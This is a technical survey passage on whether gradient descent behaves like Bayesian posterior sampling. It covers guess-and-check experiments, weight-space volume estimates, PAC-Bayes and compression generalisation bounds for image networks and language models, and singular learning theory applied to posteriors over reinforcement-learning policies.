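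Peleg and Hein tried to separate the effects of SGD and architecture by varying network size and comparing how the accuracy of SGD and of guess and check changed. They used LeNet, a plain fully connected network and a small residual network, with at most 32 training images. When they widened the networks, SGD became more accurate, but the accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, as did the chance that a random network fits the data. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. When they added layers, guess and check became less accurate, and SGD either did too or stayed level, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture.

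(Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess and check improves with width. They compared networks within ranges of normalised loss, and Peleg and Hein argue that this normalisation doesn't allow comparisons between different widths. With a normalisation based on how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed.)

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network built from a product of weight matrices. It proves that, in this model, guess and check generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows. Neither trend matches what Peleg and Hein measured in image networks, so conclusions about width and depth may not carry over between kinds of model.

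Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that guess and check can generalise even in very large ReLU networks, provided that a small network explains the data. Let the small network have width w and depth d, and the large one width W and depth D. If we pick weights uniformly at random from those that fit n examples, then with high probability the error on new inputs is at most about

wdWD/n,

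leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof counts the ways of embedding the small network in the large one. Roughly, this requires controlling only the weights that feed into w neurons in each layer, about wWD in all, and most of the others can take any value. (The extra factor d allows for the greater precision that deep networks may need.) With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, about 100,000 of the ten million weights need controlling. The existence of the small network thus guarantees that a reasonable share of the large network's weight settings fits the data, which is the condition for a good marginal-likelihood bound.

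The result covers only random selection, not gradient descent. Its bound grows with the network's width W, so it can't explain why wider networks do better when trained with SGD. Madhow and Wang extend the result to training data with wrong labels, but the error bound is about Wε when a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, this bound is useful only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong.

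Other experiments replaced gradient descent with searches that are less random than guess and check. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 11 gradient methods with two others on the same image network, and all 13 generalised far better than a linear model. Chiang and colleagues tried Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time. It could handle more examples than guess and check, and its accuracy was similar to SGD's. Good generalisation evidently doesn't require one particular optimiser. But these searches, like gradient descent, move locally from a starting point, so, as Chiang and colleagues accept, their success is not evidence that any of them samples from the posterior.

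### Measuring the volume around a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure the volume around weights that training has already found, since nobody can guess the weights of a large network. They move from those weights in a random direction until the network's outputs differ from the original outputs by more than a fixed KL divergence. The distance travelled is the radius r in that direction. With N weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions.

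The large exponent makes this average hard to estimate. With a million weights, a direction whose radius is 1% longer counts more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much. A few rare directions therefore dominate the average, and random sampling almost always misses them, so the estimate is usually far too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling more often in directions where the outputs change slowly, which they identify from information Adam already collects during training. The corrected method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so when two versions disagree, the larger estimate is the better one.

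For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that a random initialisation has about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the region around the trained weights, or roughly 12 powers of ten per weight. Other regions of weight space may compute nearly the same function, so the function's prior probability could be higher.

Every function that fits a large body of text will have a tiny probability, so a tiny probability doesn't count against the posterior account. The relative volumes of the alternatives matter instead. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that had overfitted and generalised badly had smaller volumes than those that generalised well, as the volume hypothesis predicts. They also found that the volume shrinks as a language model trains. However, testing whether training finds each region in proportion to its volume would also require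 training many models and counting how many end up in each region.

Scherlis and Belrose themselves think real networks probably don't sample from the posterior. They prefer the weaker claim that a network's chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to that region's prior probability, though the optimiser may favour some parts of the region over others. If they are right, the posterior might predict which broad kind of solution a network learns, but not traits that vary within a region.

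They also suggest why Adam and similar methods often generalise worse than plain SGD. The architecture gives some functions more of weight space than others, and these methods partly compensate for that, which may remove some of the advantage simple functions have. Natural gradient descent is an extreme version that works with changes in the function rather than in the weights, and they expect it to generalise badly.

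### The dispute over Bayesian samplers

For networks between tiny ones and language models in size, researchers can approximate the posterior with *Monte Carlo* methods. These take a long random walk through weight space, and in the long run the time spent in each region is proportional to its posterior probability. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues applied such a method to networks of ordinary width. They found larger differences between the posterior and SGD than the Gaussian-process studies had, and the posterior's predictions were worse than SGD's.

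*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower but more accurate method. Its results were mixed, although critics of the Bayesian account sometimes cite it too as a case where the posterior did worse than SGD. Predictions averaged over the posterior samples were better than those of standard training on ordinary test data, but surprisingly poor when the test data came from a different distribution, such as corrupted images.

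Defenders of the posterior account reply that the sampler missed parts of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran several random walks and compared the variation between walks with the variation within each one. A ratio near 1 suggests that the walks explored the same regions. For predictions on test data, the ratio was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDb. But it was very large for some individual weights, so the walks had not covered the same parts of weight space. If they spent too little time in the largest regions, they would have undercounted the simple functions that the prior favours.

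Disagreement about the weights doesn't prove that the walks sampled different functions. Swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the function, so walks confined to different mirror images of the same region would disagree about the weights while sampling the same functions. The walks' agreement on predictions doesn't prove that they covered the whole posterior either, because they could all have missed the same large region. The diagnostics therefore don't show whether the poor predictions come from the sampler or the posterior.

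Part of the defence is that no other method can do better than exact Bayesian updating, which is true on average if the true functions are drawn from the prior. But nobody designed the distribution of random initial weights to describe photographs, so another method could do better on them. Peleg and Hein's experiment used guess and check, which has no sampler error, and SGD was clearly more accurate than a typical draw from the posterior.

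But Bayesian prediction averages over many draws, and the average can be much more accurate than a single draw. If 83% of the guessed networks classified each test image correctly, a majority vote among them would get every image right. SGD's predictions may therefore end up close to the majority vote. SGD would then approximate Bayesian *prediction* well without sampling from the posterior, and a behavior found in a minority of the draws could be almost absent from the trained networks.

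### How far the posterior can be trusted

The evidence that training samples from the posterior is strongest for wide networks that learn easy yes/no tasks from thousands of clean labels. In these networks, the posterior probability of each common function is within about a factor of ten of how often training finds it. That is close enough to explain accuracy but not a specific bias, since a behavior with a posterior probability of 5% could appear in 0.5% to 50% of training runs.

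For small networks trained on a few dozen examples, a typical posterior draw is a poor predictor of the accuracy SGD reaches, though it may still show the effect of a change in architecture, such as extra layers. When many labels are wrong, even a wide network can end up far from the posterior. For language models, volume estimates can show that one trained network occupies more of weight space than another, but it is still a hypothesis that a model has some trait *because* the prior favoured it. Reinforcement learning adds another difference from posterior sampling, because an agent's actions help determine its own training data.

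In all these settings, how easily the optimiser can reverse the posterior's ranking of two behaviors depends largely on their posterior odds. If one behavior is a billion times as probable as the other, the optimiser would need an enormous bias of its own to do so. If it is only three times as probable, a different batch size might be enough, and the only reliable way to find out is to train the network many times and count how often each behavior appears.

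## Whether a tight bound explains generalisation

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any Q, so researchers can compute one without knowing whether gradient descent samples from the posterior. They choose a prior, train a network, pick a Q close to that network and calculate the bound. For years the bounds were useless because they put the error above 100%. Since 2017 the bounds have improved so much that some researchers now think they explain why networks generalise.

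### Bounds for perturbed weights

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The prior was a Gaussian over the weights, centred on the random starting weights. Q was another Gaussian, initially centred on the trained weights, so each prediction came from a slightly perturbed network. They then adjusted the centre and widths of Q by gradient descent to minimise the bound.

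The KL divergence between two such bell curves is a sum over the weights. If a weight has variance λ under the prior and s under Q, and the two centres are a distance d apart, it contributes

½ [(s + d²)/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s)].

A weight that doesn't affect accuracy can keep its prior distribution and add nothing to the KL divergence. A weight that keeps its prior mean but needs a variance 100 times smaller adds about 1.8 nats. So a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can have a small KL divergence if most of them don't need to be precise.

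| Hidden layers and labels | Weights | KL (nats) | Bound on error | Test error, perturbed | Test error, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 neurons, true labels | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Two of 1,200 neurons, true labels | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| One of 600 neurons, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% | 50.8% |

The bound clearly separates true labels from random ones, but it is about five times the error of the perturbed network. In the first two rows, the larger network also has a worse bound, even though it was slightly more accurate before the perturbation. One likely reason is that this prior measures distance from a single starting point in weight space, without accounting for all the other weight settings that compute the same function. Dziugaite and Roy suspect that accounting for these symmetries would tighten the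 bound substantially.

### Bounds from file size

Another way to get a bound is to compress the trained network. If the prior gives a probability of about 2^(−C) to a network that fits in a file of C bits, and Q puts all its weight on that one network, the KL divergence is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C nats, where the second term accounts for marking where the file ends. The bound then depends on the training error and the file size, whatever method produced the file.

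*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied this to networks compressed with standard engineering tools. It guaranteed an error below 96.5% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing gives an error of 99.9%. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight".

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) made the files much smaller by changing how they trained the networks. They wrote the weights as θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. They trained only w, rather than adjusting every weight separately. They then rounded each entry of w to one of a few values and encoded the more common values with fewer bits. For MNIST, the file shrank from 6.23 kilobytes in the earlier work to 0.38 kilobytes,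 which is about one bit for every 20 training images.

| Dataset | Error of guessing | Bound, prior fixed in advance | Bound, network pretrained on other images | Bound, prior fitted to part of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
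| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

Good CIFAR-10 networks of the time misclassified fewer than 5% of test images, so an error bound of 58.2% leaves most of their accuracy unexplained.

Lotfi and colleagues found that on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected network of the same size, consistent with its higher accuracy. When they shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network lost its advantage in both compression and accuracy. When they shuffled the labels, no network that fitted them was compressible, and every bound rose to 100%. Replacing SGD's random batches with the full training set barely changed the bounds, which went from 11.55% to 11.2% on MNIST and from 74.7% to 75.3% for a residual network on CIFAR-10. They conclude that SGD's randomness may help but isn't needed to explain why networks generalise well.

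Lotfi and colleagues' bounds have the same problem with model size as Dziugaite and Roy's, though. They give better guarantees for models with fewer weights, while larger models usually generalise better. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that better compression methods might reverse the trend.

### Bounds for language models

The newest bounds apply the same method to the last stage of training a language model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started from Qwen3.5-4B, a pretrained model with about four billion weights, and trained it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions and coding tasks. They first trained a "teacher" in the usual way, then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each later rounded to one of five values.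 The prior favours models whose changes from the pretrained model have short descriptions, and Q puts all its probability on the student.

A student language model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu and colleagues handle this by drawing all the random numbers in advance, independently of the student. Each answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the student, and the usual proof applies.

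For the mathematics student, the description takes 7,726 bits and there are 456,285 training problems. With 64 attempts per problem and δ = 0.05, the main penalty is

(1 + 1/√64) √( [7,726 ln 2 + 2 ln 7,726 + ln 60] / (2 × 456,285) ) ≈ 0.086.

Estimating the student's accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 0.022. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore about 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy. Across the four kinds of task, this gap ranged from 6 to 11 points, and the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the untuned model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points.

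The paper also gives a bound on the reward used to train the model to write database queries, which ranges from −1 to 1. It reports a guarantee of 0.56 for a student that scores 0.64, while the untuned model scores 0.04. (With a range of 2, the paper's own formula seems to give a penalty of 0.12 rather than 0.08, so the guarantee should probably be nearer 0.52.)

The guarantees come close to the measured performance, but they cover very little of the learning. The bound counts no bits for the pretrained model, so it doesn't explain how pretraining made such a large improvement possible with fewer than 8,000 bits. The guarantees also require the pretrained model to be independent of the training problems, which is hard to verify when many of the problems are public.

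Bounds for general text prediction are much weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of features it uses from a learned dictionary of its internal activity. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the measured loss is 7.37 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). The bound is 14.84 bits, and uniform guessing gives 15.62. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the correct token of about 1 in 165 for the model, 1 in 29,000 for the bound and 1 in 50,000 for guessing. Gemma-2B, a larger model, has a better bound of 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. The bound for GPT-2 Small becomes vacuous with 32,000 calibration tokens instead of 200,000.

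### What the marginal-likelihood bound tracks

Instead of these priors, the marginal-likelihood bound uses P(f), the prior over functions of a randomly initialised network, so its test results are more relevant to the posterior account. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested it in more than 1,000 experiments on 19 architectures and five image datasets. The architectures ranged from simple fully connected networks to the much deeper image networks ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

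The bound followed the measured error when the researchers changed the dataset, randomised some of the labels, added training examples or switched architectures. It even captured the difference between average pooling and max pooling, two ways of summarising patches of an image. It did not capture the effects of the optimiser or network width, because it has no term for the optimiser and the calculation of P(S) assumes infinite width.

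Valle-Pérez and Louis describe the bound as non-vacuous and a reasonably good quantitative guide. How loose should we expect it to be? As explained above, ln(1/P(S)) adds up the posterior's surprise at each new label. Suppose the error after k examples follows a power law, ck^(−α), as it often does in practice. When errors are small, each label adds at least about ck^(−α), so the bound is at least roughly

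(1/m) Σₖ ck^(−α) ≈ cm^(−α) / (1 − α),

which is 1/(1 − α) times the final error. For α = 0.3 the factor is 1.4, and for α = 0.5 it is 2. The bound therefore falls with the same exponent as the error. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that, under a power law, it is asymptotically optimal up to a constant.

Confident mistakes make the bound looser than this. Suppose the posterior gives the correct label 99% probability on nine inputs and 1% on a tenth input. The average error is 10.8%, but the average surprise is 0.47 nats, which corresponds to a bound of about 37%.

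The numerical approximation to P(S) is less of a problem here than it was for comparing individual functions, because a 10% error in ln P(S) changes the bound by only about 10%. If the approximation overestimates P(S), though, the computed bounds are somewhat too low. Like every result about the Bayesian posterior, the bound applies to networks trained by SGD only to the extent that SGD resembles posterior sampling.

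### Wilson's case for a soft preference

Wilson thinks results like these explain much of what seemed mysterious about networks with more weights than training examples. In his view, a model should be judged by which functions it prefers among those that fit the data, not by everything it could fit. He calls this preference a *soft inductive bias*, as opposed to a hard restriction that rules functions out.

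His main example is a polynomial with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher powers of x, such as f(x) = w₁x + w₂x² with the penalty 10w₁² + 100w₂². Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the penalty is smallest at w₁ = 10/11 and w₂ = 1/11, which gives nearly a straight line. If we add the point (2, 4), only w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 fit exactly, which gives the parabola x². A model restricted to straight lines could not fit all three points. If the model had both terms but no penalty, the first two points would not favour the nearly straight line over any other exact fit.

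The same approach works for very large models. Wilson fits polynomials of degree 150 that describe simple data sensibly but can also fit pure noise. He also shows that a Gaussian process reproduces the random-label result on CIFAR-10. It fits noisy labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well, and its marginal likelihood falls as more labels are altered. The ability to fit noise and the ability to generalise are therefore not unique to neural networks.

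Wilson's recipe for a trained network is to put its training loss and compressed file size into the bound. A large network can have a low training loss and still compress to a small file. This is a good answer to the claim that having many weights must lead to overfitting. It is a weaker explanation of why bigger networks are *better*, because Lotfi and colleagues' bounds favour smaller ones.

A tight bound shows that training found a compressible function, but because the bound holds for any optimiser and any prior, it doesn't show that a preference for compressible functions is why training found it.

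### Two arguments that such bounds must fail

Many classical bounds rely on *uniform convergence*, which limits the gap between training and generalisation error for every function in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed cases in which this approach fails for linear classifiers and neural networks trained by gradient descent. In these cases, the bounds are nearly vacuous even if the set includes only functions that training produces, all of which have low error.

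A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs come from a continuous range, each has an equally likely mirror image, and the correct answer is always no. A learner produces a function that answers no everywhere except on the mirror images of its training inputs. Its generalisation error is zero, because a new input is almost never one of these mirror images. But the mirrored training set is just as likely as the original, and the function gets every example in it wrong. A bound that covers all the learned functions on that mirrored set must therefore allow for a 100% gap between error on the set and error on new inputs.

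Part of this argument doesn't apply to PAC-Bayes bounds. The marginal-likelihood bound covers only functions that fit the training set, and the troublesome function doesn't fit the mirrored set. Some empirical evidence also supports the distinction. Nagarajan and Kolter found that common bounds based on the size of the weights rise with more training data while the error falls, whereas the marginal-likelihood bound falls as it should.

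But PAC-Bayes can't certify the strange learner either. The learned function records the exact position of every training input, so any prior fixed in advance would almost certainly give it zero probability. A bound could certify the rule "always no", which also fits the training data, but the learner found a different function.

Livni and Moran (2020) object to PAC-Bayes itself in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, using a very easy learning problem. The inputs are points on a line, labelled "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it. With 1,000 examples, a learner that puts its threshold at the lowest "yes" example will have an error below 0.3% at least 95% of the time. Yet they prove that for any algorithm that learns thresholds, there is a distribution of data on which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily bad.

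The difficulty is easiest to see for a fixed prior. If we divide the line into a million intervals, at least one has a prior probability of at most one in a million. If all the data and the true threshold lie in that interval, a Q that puts all its probability there has a KL divergence from the prior of at least ln 1,000,000, about 14 nats. We can make the divergence as large as we like by using finer intervals, although the learning problem gets no harder.

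In practice this matters little, because computers store numbers with finite precision. With a uniform prior over all 32-bit thresholds, the bound's complexity term is 22 nats, which gives an error bound of about 3% with 1,000 examples. Banerjee and Montúfar also prove a PAC-Bayes bound that doesn't depend on precision. They draw examples in pairs and toss a coin to choose which one in each pair goes into the training set. The prior may depend on the whole pool but not on the coin tosses. With 1,000 pairs, the lowest "yes" example is one of at most 2,000 points, so a uniform prior over these points gives a complexity term under 8 nats at any precision.

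Livni and Moran's result shows that a learner can generalise well for reasons unrelated to a small KL divergence from a fixed prior. It doesn't invalidate any bound that researchers have computed.

### Certifying a different network

The networks with good guarantees are often ones that nobody would use. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds cover perturbed networks with about 1.9 to 2.5 times the error of the originals. Lotfi and colleagues' bound covers a network trained in a restricted way and then rounded. Zhu and colleagues' bound covers a student network, which keeps between 84% and 97% of its teacher's performance.

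One reply is that the original network is close to the certified version. Dziugaite and Roy found that the SGD weights stayed well inside the region that Q covers. But their bound limits only the average error over that region, so a single point inside it could have unusually high error.

A better reply is to measure how often the two networks disagree. The original can be wrong only where the substitute is wrong or where the two differ, so

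error of original ≤ error of substitute + rate of disagreement.

Estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. If a compressed network has an error bound of 11.6% and disagrees with the original on 3% of inputs, the original's error is at most 14.6%, plus a small allowance for sampling error. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses certifiable substitutes, and *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) uses compressibility to bound the error of the uncompressed network. Than and Phan (2025) seek non-vacuous bounds without modifying the trained network.

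This answers the objection for guarantees. But with a substitute, the original always gets a weaker guarantee than its compressed version. The original is usually more accurate, so the bound doesn't account for whatever makes it better.

### Priors that have already seen data

Lotfi and colleagues get their tightest bounds by fitting the prior to part of the training set and computing the bound on the rest. On CIFAR-10, this reduces the bound from 58.2% to 16.6%. Banerjee and Montúfar's analysis helps explain the improvement. For a given learning method, the average KL divergence between posterior and prior is smallest when the prior is the average of the method's posteriors over all possible training sets. Fitting the prior to part of the data is a practical way to approximate that average.

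When the prior is fitted to part of the data, most of the learning happens before the bound applies. Lotfi and colleagues found that the KL divergence often fell almost to zero, because the network had learned nearly everything from the first part of the data. The second part then served as little more than a test set. Testing the prior network on that second part gave a simple bound that was competitive with earlier published PAC-Bayes bounds, and sometimes better. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reanalysed 14 published results with fitted priors and found that an ordinary test-set bound was tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate in 13 of them.

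Picard-Weibel and colleagues also use this to explain why, in some experiments, the KL divergence did not grow with the size of the network. The priors in these experiments had already been trained on the first part of the data. Larger networks generalised better from that part, so they had less left to change on the second. The bound doesn't explain why they generalised better, although the KL result had looked like evidence that PAC-Bayes could account for the success of large networks.

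Pretrained language models raise the same issue in a milder form. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies bounds for choosing the wording of a prompt. Under a uniform prior over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt adds 216 nats to the bound's complexity term, which is far too large for a useful bound with 100 examples. A prior that favours sensible prompts makes this term much smaller. The resulting bound is valid, but sensible prompts work because of how the model was trained.

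The obvious defence is to use priors that haven't seen the data, as Lotfi and colleagues do in their main results. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reply that the explanation is then that good networks are compressible, and PAC-Bayes only converts that idea into a number. They use an example to show how much information a prior must contain. Suppose a prior on MNIST groups the images perfectly by digit but assigns the ten labels to the groups at random. It gives the correct labelling a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is high enough for the 1.5% guarantee discussed earlier. If it instead sorts the images into 20 groups, each containing a single digit, and labels each group at random, the probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too low for that guarantee.

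They doubt that deep networks have a natural prior that meets this standard. In very wide fully connected networks, the random functions become insensitive to the input as the number of layers grows without limit, and the bound becomes loose or vacuous. But networks used in practice have finite depth, and Valle-Pérez and Louis got non-vacuous bounds from the priors of untrained networks, including quite deep ones, so random initialisation evidently can supply a suitable prior. The bound does not explain why these architectures make the labels of real photographs so much more probable than random labels.

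### Equal bounds, opposite predictions

A bound can be tight without explaining why a network generalises. A test score, for example, can give a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes, but it doesn't explain why the network does well. Dziugaite and Roy's network with one layer of 600 neurons misclassified 1.8% of 10,000 test images, which guarantees an error of no more than about 2.3%. Their PAC-Bayes bound for the perturbed version was 16.1%.

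A PAC-Bayes bound can be more informative than a test score because it connects accuracy to a bias that existed before training. When shuffling the labels makes networks incompressible, or when P(S) falls as the labels become more random, we learn something about the match between networks and data. But the bound doesn't identify which functions the network is biased towards.

Suppose only two functions, f and g, fit all 1,000 training examples. One architecture gives f a prior probability of 10% and g a prior probability of 0.1%, and another architecture reverses these numbers. In both cases P(S) is 0.101, and the marginal-likelihood bound guarantees an average error below 1%. But the posterior probability of f is 99% under the first architecture and 1% under the second. If f and g are policies that earn the same reward by going to different corners of a maze, the bound doesn't explain which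 corner the trained policy goes to, because it is the same for both architectures.

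## From labels to rewards: a posterior over policies

The posteriors and bounds so far all depend on labelled examples, but a mouse in a maze gets no labels. If it goes left and finds no cheese, it learns that going left earned nothing, but not what going right would have earned. The 0–1 likelihood doesn't work for policies either, because regret comes in degrees.

The data also depend on what the agent does, whereas a set of training photographs stays the same whatever the network predicts. A mouse that never enters the right half of its maze collects no data about that half. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) uses *coverage* to mean how well the data include the situations a policy would meet. If an agent must learn from a fixed set of recordings that lacks coverage, it cannot reliably improve without further assumptions.

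Finally, an agent's successive steps are correlated, while the PAC-Bayes proof above needs independent examples.

### Turning regret into a likelihood

Elliott and colleagues replace the missing labels by treating low regret as high likelihood. For an episode with full record τ, the regret g(τ) is the best expected return from the same starting position minus the return the agent got. They give a set of episodes the likelihood e^(−total regret), following a principle from control theory that makes probability proportional to e^(−cost).

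This likelihood is a convention. With noisy labels, the labeller's error rate fixed β, but nothing comparable fixes the scale of a reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the posterior as doubling β.

The total regret of the recorded episodes describes the policies that produced them, while the posterior has to judge every possible policy. Elliott and colleagues correct for the difference with *importance weights*. If weights wᵢ produced episode τᵢ, the estimated regret of a candidate policy with weights w is

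Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ [q(τᵢ|w) / q(τᵢ|wᵢ)] g(τᵢ),

where q(τ|w) is the probability of the episode under the policy with weights w. The ratio counts an episode more heavily if the candidate would have produced it more often. Both probabilities contain the same factors for the environment's behavior, which cancel, so the calculation needs only the two policies' action probabilities.

Suppose a mouse chooses between a left door with cheese behind it (regret 0) and a right door with nothing behind it (regret 1). It chooses by coin toss in each of 100 episodes and takes each door 50 times. A candidate policy goes left with probability 0.9, so each right-door episode has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The candidate's estimated regret is 50 × 0.2/100 = 0.1, which equals its true regret. The unweighted average, 0.5, is the regret of the coin-tossing policy.

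With a prior density φ(w) over the weights, the Gibbs posterior over policies is

p(w | data) = φ(w) e^(−nβGₙ(w)) / Z.

The estimate Gₙ is correct on average but can be far off in any one sample. Suppose the mouse takes the right door with probability 1/1,000 in each episode. In 100 episodes it will probably never go right. Every recorded episode then has weight zero for the policy "always go right", so that policy's estimated regret is zero. If the mouse goes right once in those 100 episodes, that episode has weight 1,000 and the estimate is 10, although the true regret is 1. Long episodes make this worse, because the weight is a product over all the steps. If the mouse chooses each of 20 moves by a coin toss, any particular sequence of moves occurs about once in a million episodes, and an episode that matches it has a weight of about a million.

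### The local learning coefficient

The posterior probability of a policy depends on its regret and on how many nearby weight settings do almost as well. *Singular learning theory*, which Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many weight settings compute the same function, describes these nearby settings with one number, the *local learning coefficient* λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution that have regret at most ε above the solution's. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ.

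Three invented regret functions of two weights show how λ behaves.

| Extra regret near the solution | Weights with extra regret up to ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of area πε | 1 |
| w₁² | A strip of width 2√ε | ½ |
| w₁⁴ | A strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | ¼ |

In the second row, w₂ has no effect, which halves the coefficient. In the third, w₁ also matters, but small errors in it do very little harm, so λ is not a count of the weights in use. Halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it requires λ more bits of precision in the weights.

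The posterior weight of a region follows from this volume. With β = 1, a setting whose regret exceeds the solution's by ε is weighted by an extra factor e^(−nε), so settings with ε far above 1/n hardly count. The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−nG) V(1/n), where G is the regret at the solution, and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the total weight is the region's *free energy*,

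F ≈ nG + λ ln n.

A region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability. Elliott and colleagues prove a version of this formula for the importance-weighted posterior, with the estimated regret Gₙ in place of G.

To estimate λ for a trained network, they start a random walk at its weights and sample from the Gibbs posterior, with an added penalty that keeps the walk close to those weights. The average rise in regret during the walk, multiplied by nβ, is the estimate. They set nβ to 1,000, so an average rise of 0.028 gives λ = 28. The penalty needs careful tuning. If it is too weak, the walk may drift to policies no better than a generic one, and if it is too strong, noise hides the rise in regret.

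### When a better policy overtakes a simpler one

Suppose policy 1 is simpler than policy 2 but has a higher regret. Write δλ for the amount by which policy 2's learning coefficient is higher and δG for the amount by which policy 1's regret is higher. The difference in free energy is

F₁ − F₂ ≈ n δG − δλ ln n.

The posterior favours the simple policy while this is negative. The two are level at the number of episodes n* that satisfies

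n*/ln n* = δλ/δG.

With δλ = 100 and δG = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2,000 and n* is about 19,800.

| Episodes n | Cost of policy 1's extra regret, 0.05n | Cost of policy 2's extra complexity, 100 ln n | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 691 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 500 | 921 | Simple |
| 19,800 | 990 | 989 | About equal |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 1,082 | Complex |

The difference of 100 is realistic for a small network. Elliott and colleagues estimated coefficients of about 28, 126 and 329 for successive policies of agents in a gridworld, a maze of square cells.

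Near n*, the odds in favour of the better policy grow roughly exponentially with the number of episodes, so the change is abrupt. Another 100 episodes multiply the odds by about 90. Elliott and colleagues call such a jump a Bayesian phase transition. If the better policy helps only in rare situations, the jump comes much later. With δG = 0.001 instead of 0.05, n* is about 1.4 million episodes.

If two policies have exactly the same regret, the odds increasingly favor the simpler one as the number of episodes n grows. The odds change in proportion to n^δλ, so a difference of 1 in λ multiplies them by 10,000 after 10,000 episodes. This happens because the weights must come closer to zero regret as n grows, and the volume that remains shrinks faster around the policy with the higher λ. Under exact fitting with yes/no labels, more examples didn't change the odds between two functions that fit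 them all, because a function defined by its yes/no answers always occupies the same region of weight space.

The formula leaves out terms that don't grow with n, including the prior density and the constant in front of ε^λ. These can matter a great deal at realistic values of n. If one region starts with 10²⁰ times the volume of another, their λ values must differ by 5 to cancel that advantage at 10,000 episodes.

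### What the theorem assumes

The main assumption is that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. A slot machine that pays 1 half the time violates this assumption, because the best expected return is 0.5 and a lucky episode earns 1. Without the assumption, luck could make the estimated total regrets of two equally good policies differ by an amount that grows like √n. At 10,000 episodes, √n is 100 and ln n is only about 9, so luck could easily outweigh a difference in complexity.

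The crossover needs a further condition because policy 1 is not optimal. Near a non-optimal policy, weight settings with almost the same regret must also get almost the same estimate from each episode. Elliott and colleagues state that this condition needs checking case by case.

Other conditions fit real training less well. The proof treats the episodes as independent given the policies that produced them, but in training, each policy depends on earlier episodes. The policies that collect the data must also converge to a suboptimal policy that still tries every action, whereas training aims for an optimal one. Finally, the policy must be a very smooth function of the weights. The network in the gridworld experiments uses ReLUs, which have a corner at zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

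The formula is also exact only in the limit of infinite data, so any n* calculated from it is approximate. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critical essay, warns that with finite data the formula's error can be very large for networks with many weights, perhaps exponential in the number of weights.

Most importantly, the theorem describes an ideal posterior, not gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between the two an open challenge. To compare them, they let n be the number of training episodes so far and take only qualitative predictions from the theory. Regret should fall in sudden drops, and λ should rise at each drop.

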